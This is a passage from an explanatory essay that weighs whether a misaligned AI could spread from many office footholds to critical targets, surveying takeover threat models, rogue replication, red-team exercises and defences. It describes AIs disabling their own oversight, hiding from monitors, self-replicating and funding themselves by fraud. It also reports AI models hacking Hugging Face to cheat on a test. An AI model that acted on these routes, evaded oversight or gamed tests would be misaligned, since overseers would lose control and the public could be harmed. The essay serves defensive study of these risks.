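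A company could also have a model search its own network for routes like the five-step one that AISI found. For £150, the outage-planning company might learn that an old test account on the engineer's laptop leads to the cloud console. The company would have an advantage over an intruder doing the same search, because it could give the model a full list of accounts and permissions and wouldn't have to avoid detection.

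After defenders find a route, they still have to close it. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An intruder loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, but a company whose own agent wrongly disconnects the billing system can't send out its bills. The company will therefore want a person to approve the agent's decisions, which could delay the response if that person is asleep when the intruder's agent starts work.

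### What speed does not change

Speed helps an intruder most against defences that need somebody to react. If an intruder can take over a cloud account in three hours, an alert that nobody reads until morning is of little use. A session that expires after 12 hours also gives a fast agent plenty of time. Companies may therefore have to let software cut off suspicious accounts automatically and accept that it will sometimes lock out a genuine employee.

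AI helps much less against defences that require something the intruder doesn't have. Suppose the outage-planning company requires a second administrator to approve any new account with control of the cloud. An agent on the first administrator's laptop can prepare the request almost instantly, but it still has to wait for the colleague's approval. If it sends a hundred requests, the colleague will probably phone the first administrator to ask why.

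A human intruder has to use working hours to watch a laptop for the moment when its owner gets temporary access to production. An AI agent could watch a thousand laptops and act on whichever one got access first. Making access temporary therefore hinders an agent less than it hinders a person, while requiring a second approver on a separate, well-protected computer hinders both about equally.

The same is true of a missing connection or a password that nobody has reused. Cathedral's agents failed against Anthropic's own software, and a password stopped Claude at the water utility.

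## The argument from many footholds to a few critical targets

The argument that a misaligned AI could get from ordinary office computers to critical systems depends on the AI having footholds in many organisations. A missing connection between the two can stop an intruder at one organisation, but an intruder with footholds in hundreds needs only one that has left the connection open. The argument has six premises.

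1. A misaligned AI has footholds in many organisations.
2. Some of these organisations are AI labs or utilities, or employ the people who administer large cloud accounts.
3. At some of them, a machine that the AI controls has a path to the target, which may be a cloud console, a model's weights or a control system.
4. The AI can follow that path.
5. It does so before defenders evict it.
6. The control it gains lasts, and matters.

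Each premise builds on the ones before it, so defenders need to make only one of them false.

### Takeover scenarios that use hacked machines

Writers on AI risk have argued for parts of this chain more often than for the whole chain. *Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, written for a 2023 research fellowship, criticises AI takeover stories for skipping how a large cyberattack would unfold, and uses the SolarWinds attack to fill in the details. It estimates that an attack on a government department or critical infrastructure takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled human work.

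The time an AI would need for the same attack is the 10,000 hours divided by the product of three numbers: how many copies are running, how fast each works compared with a person, and the share of their effort they can spend on the attack without their overseers noticing. A hundred copies that each work five times as fast as a person and spend 1% of their effort on the attack would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. If nobody oversaw them, they could spend all their effort on it and finish in 20 hours. The inputs are guesses about future systems, but the formula shows how much an AI would gain by running where nobody is watching.

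*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with merely human skills could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. People could shut down the AIs' servers, so the AIs would first need a safe base. The base might be property rented by human allies, or a company's own servers with faked records of what the AIs were doing. The AIs would infiltrate computers worldwide from this base, whereas in the six-premise argument they start from computers they have already infiltrated.

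In his interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that the critical target is the servers the AI runs on. The tools that train, monitor and restrict an AI are programs on those servers. An AI that took over the servers could disable its oversight while its developers kept receiving good reports, and it would not need to escape or control any outside laptops.

METR's *Rogue replication threat model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. The agents could pay for hardware through fraud, since 5% of the market for business email scams would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

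Other writers start from human decisions. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyber-weapons are a credible path to catastrophe. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* describes four scenarios, one of which is a cyberattack that goes wrong. All four assume an AI with superhuman hacking skills. It estimates the probability that something like each scenario is possible at between 3% and 20%.

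### Footholds in many organisations

Human intruders have had footholds in thousands of organisations at once, so the first premise is clearly possible. It is less clear whether an AI would seek footholds for its own purposes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that current systems may not yet have lasting motives to copy themselves, although agents have tried to do so in controlled tests. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks the problem is probably less urgent for now than ordinary credential theft and compromised suppliers.

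In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to escape human control. Later events such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the attack on Perplexity have weakened that objection to the argument. But in both cases people had set the AI to work on hacking, so neither settles whether an AI would choose to hack without such direction.

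An AI that could tamper with a popular program's updates would not have to break into organisations one by one. A software maker can prevent this tampering by making sure that no single account, whether used by a person or an AI, can change a release. It can also build each release again on a separate system and compare the results, which would probably have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds. Customers can wait before installing updates, but this helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime.

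### The right organisations among them

Most organisations are of no use to an intruder who wants model weights or control of a power grid. Herley (2012) explains in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attackers, like defenders, have a problem with false positives, because they waste effort on victims who look promising but yield nothing. The rarer good victims are, the fewer of them an attacker can profitably pursue.

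Suppose an AI has footholds in 10,000 organisations, of which 200 are suitable, and its sorting method picks out all 200 but also 5% of the rest. That gives it 490 false leads alongside the 200 real ones. If only 20 organisations are suitable, it has 499 false leads alongside 20 real ones. Each false lead it follows gives somebody another chance to notice.

An AI that can easily read the mail at every organisation should make fewer such mistakes than a human group. AI labs also use the same common software as everyone else. The TanStack malware, for example, infected two OpenAI computers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who considers providers of AI infrastructure extremely vulnerable, because advanced models will work with their systems extensively and would gain a lot from controlling them.

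This premise would not hold for a lab or utility that kept mass-market programs off all its computers, but few organisations could work that way. Keeping such programs off only the machines that give access to the target is more practical.

### A path to the target

Dedicated computers for administrators, strict limits on outgoing data and one-way connections can leave office machines with no route to the target. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that this kind of protection might work even against a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, because such an AI would still be bound by physics and mathematics. For example, it could not decode a message encrypted with a truly random key that is the same length as the message, kept secret and never reused. They call this a hypothesis and do not promise perfect containment.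 They hope such safeguards would block some of the AI's actions, and delay and expose others.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that people have already bypassed many of the recommended safeguards. For example, Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reached machines with no internet connection. The paper also says that securing the world's critical systems could take years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly.

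Stuxnet shows that disconnecting a system doesn't fully protect it, but it is weak evidence that attackers could reach such a system from arbitrary office laptops, because its makers designed it for one kind of target. A more common weakness is a forgotten connection, like the mobile network through which intruders reached the smaller Polish heating plant, so someone has to keep checking for such connections.

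### The ability to follow it

Even when a diagram shows a path to a target, an intruder may fail to get through several unfamiliar systems along the way. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, into an isolated virtual network. Individual agents were unreliable at exploiting the weaknesses they found, but the worm as a whole did much better because its copies kept returning to difficult machines until an attack succeeded.

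Retrying helps less when several people, each on a separate computer, must approve a sensitive action. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend approval by several people because an AI would have to deceive or persuade each of them, risking exposure each time. Even *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes this as a stronger part of their case.

### Arrival before eviction

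The more organisations an AI has broken into, the more people might discover it, and one discovery can expose the other intrusions, as FireEye's did in the SolarWinds case.

Hugging Face detected that an autonomous agent had broken in but could not tell whose it was. According to *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*, OpenAI reportedly found out about a week later that its own models were responsible. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

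*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not easily do both, and they didn't learn that it was an AI until a week later in the game.

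Many players thought an AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible to stop. But the scenario's designers had decided that it would spread, so the exercises are evidence of how governments might respond, not of how likely the attack is.

An AI spread across office laptops would also depend on servers elsewhere, because a frontier model is far too large for an office laptop. The AI would have to run on those servers and send instructions to its footholds. If defenders found and shut down the servers, most of the footholds would stop doing anything new. Smaller models are harder to cut off this way. The experimental worm, for example, ran on a model that needed only one graphics processor.

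To evict the AI in time, defenders need software that isolates suspicious machines immediately, a way to warn other organisations over channels the AI can't read, and a developer who can quickly stop its own models. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it monitors networks well. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts a more dangerous period first, then a long-run advantage for defenders once AI writes more secure software. Neither argument would offer much reassurance to a utility whose network nobody monitors.

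### Control that lasts and matters

Past cyberattacks give some reason to doubt that a successful one would matter very much. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI points out that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack ever, caused $10 billion in damage. Very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But these figures come from attacks by humans, who mostly wanted money, information or limited disruption. An AI trying to prevent its own shutdown might use the same access very differently.

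The three targets also differ in how long an intruder could keep what it gained.

| Target | What a success gives the AI | How defenders can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud console | Data and computing power | The provider can suspend the account, but copied data stays copied |
| Model weights | A copy of the model | They can't recall the copy, but it needs powerful servers to run |
| Control system | Command of some equipment | Staff can switch to manual operation, though damaged machines may take months to replace |

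Theft can therefore be permanent without giving the thief control of anything. An AI that copied its own weights would still need somewhere to run them, and whoever rented it the servers could switch them off. Control of a power grid is more immediately dangerous but probably wouldn't last as long. In Ukraine it lasted a few hours. Shulman similarly argues that if AIs took over their own servers, people could still physically destroy the machines until the AIs had something that no longer depended on humans, or had gained control of society.

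People who have played out the later stages are less reassured. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged the world's AI servers and still lost. The shutdown took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, so the result depends on their view of what such an AI could do.

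In another RAND paper, Vermeer looks at drastic ways of fighting an AI that has spread around the world. A high-altitude nuclear explosion might damage the AI's computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but it would also damage critical infrastructure and risk a nuclear war. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't be fully effective.

Ordinary preparations help more at an earlier stage. A utility that can run its equipment by hand and restore its controllers from offline backups can quickly end an intruder's control. Cloud providers that check who is renting large numbers of AI chips can make stolen model weights harder to use. The players in RAND's exercises also wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

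### A worked example

Suppose an AI has footholds in 200 suitable organisations and an independent 1% chance of reaching the target at each. The chance that it fails at all 200 is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 87%.

Now suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody discovers the campaign and ends it everywhere before the AI reaches any target. The chance of success falls to 30% of 87%, or about 26%. If only one success in five gives lasting control, the chance of at least one lasting success is about 10%.

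All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 1%, and the 0.6% from the SolarWinds case can't replace it because it isn't a success rate. If the rate per organisation were 0.1% instead of 1%, the 87% would fall to 18%, and at 5% it would rise to almost 100%.

A single extra defence could make the difference between 1% and 0.1%. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a general formula for attacks that have to get through several defences:

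L = 1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

Here L is the chance of at least one success, p the chance that a given defence fails, n the number of defences and N the number of independent attempts. Two defences that each fail one time in ten give the 1% chance in the example. A third defence of the same quality lowers it to 0.1%. The AI would then need about 2,000 suitable organisations to get back to 87%, and there may not be that many.

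Lohn also considers attackers who learn from every failure and never have to beat the same defence twice. He calculates that 15 defences would still keep the chance of a breach below 5% against 100,000 such attackers, if each defence took an average of 20 attempts to beat and each attempt had a 5% chance of detection. Few office networks have 15 defences that fail independently.

### Shared software and shared warnings

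The 87% also depends on treating the 200 attempts as independent. Many of the organisations probably use the same login system, cloud provider and security products, so a product that blocks the AI's method at one organisation may block it at the others too. In the extreme case, the method has a 1% chance of working at all 200 organisations and a 99% chance of working at none. The average number of successes is still two, but the chance of at least one falls from 87% to 1%. Lohn observes that when today's worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) repeatedly attack a single target, their attempts are so alike that they typically all fail or all succeed.

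Shared software can also help the AI. What it learns from a failure at one organisation may help at the next one with the same setup, and it may find out from a supplier's mailbox which engineer at a utility to approach. If the chance of success rose to 2% for the second hundred organisations, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% instead of 87%. When a method works, it may work on all similar organisations at once, so the damage could be much greater than the average.

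Warnings also link the organisations. If one company finds the altered program and tells the others, they can all remove it, and the AI loses all its remaining chances at once. Lohn's model does not count the protection that one victim's repairs give to everyone else. But an AI that read the warning in somebody's email could speed up its attacks before most victims had acted.

The 70% chance of discovery isn't fixed either, because it depends on what the AI does. Suppose it tries one organisation at a time, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of discovery that ends the campaign. Discovery is twice as likely as success to come first, so the AI's overall chance of success is about one in three. Having 10,000 suitable organisations instead of 200 would make almost no difference, because the campaign would usually end long before the AI had tried them all.

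The AI could avoid this limit by attacking every organisation at once and finishing before anyone could respond. But it would have to work very quickly at all of them, and it would be far more conspicuous than the SolarWinds intruders, who worked patiently.

### One success somewhere or success at a chosen target

The 87% is the chance of success at at least one of the 200 organisations. The chance at a single organisation named in advance is still 1%, and the chance at one or more of five leading labs is about 5%. After accounting for the 70% chance of discovery, these fall to 0.3% and 1.5%.

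The difference matters because some aims can be met through many targets and others through only a few. An AI that wants computing power can use almost any large cloud account. One that wants to cause a blackout somewhere can choose the utility with the weakest protection, though that utility may serve only two small towns. An AI that wants the weights of a particular model has to get into the lab that has them or another organisation that holds a copy.

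### Mass access or a few chosen people

An intruder who wants a particular lab's weights could ignore the other 199 organisations and go after the few employees who work near them. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* contrasts attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach with attacks that take effort for each victim. The second kind is worthwhile only if value is visible and concentrated in a few victims. AI labs and large utilities meet both conditions, so an AI would not need 10,000 footholds to find out which organisations are worth targeting.

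*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why mass attacks often disappoint attackers. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth. AI makes such research much cheaper but no less noticeable.

Even idle footholds carry a risk. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-million chance of being discovered on any day, and one discovery exposes them all. An AI with 10,000 footholds would have about a 59% chance of losing them all within 90 days. With 20 footholds on chosen machines, the chance would be about 0.2%. These numbers are invented too, and getting onto the 20 chosen machines might itself be difficult and risky.

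Mass access helps most when the intruder doesn't know in advance which people or connections matter. The names of the four LastPass employees with a decryption key, for example, were not public, unlike the names of labs. An AI inside many companies might find such people by reading mail, and might discover a supplier with a standing connection to a utility. The SolarWinds and CCleaner intruders used mass access in roughly this way, to search for victims. An AI could also wait in case one of the companies became a route to a more important target, as happened when Microsoft bought a company whose engineer Storm-0558 had already compromised.

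In the most prominent case of AI models breaking into a company on their own initiative, the models chose a specific target instead of starting with mass access. *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that they were trying to cheat on a test and attacked the one company they thought might have the answers.

An AI that already works inside a lab may have even less use for thousands of office laptops. If Shulman is right, its most valuable target is the system it runs on, and its developers may give it access to parts of that system for its work. Footholds elsewhere would be useful to it mainly for obtaining computing power or affecting utilities and other outside organisations. The route from office laptops to a lab's weights would matter more to an AI that ran outside that lab, such as one trained by a rival developer.
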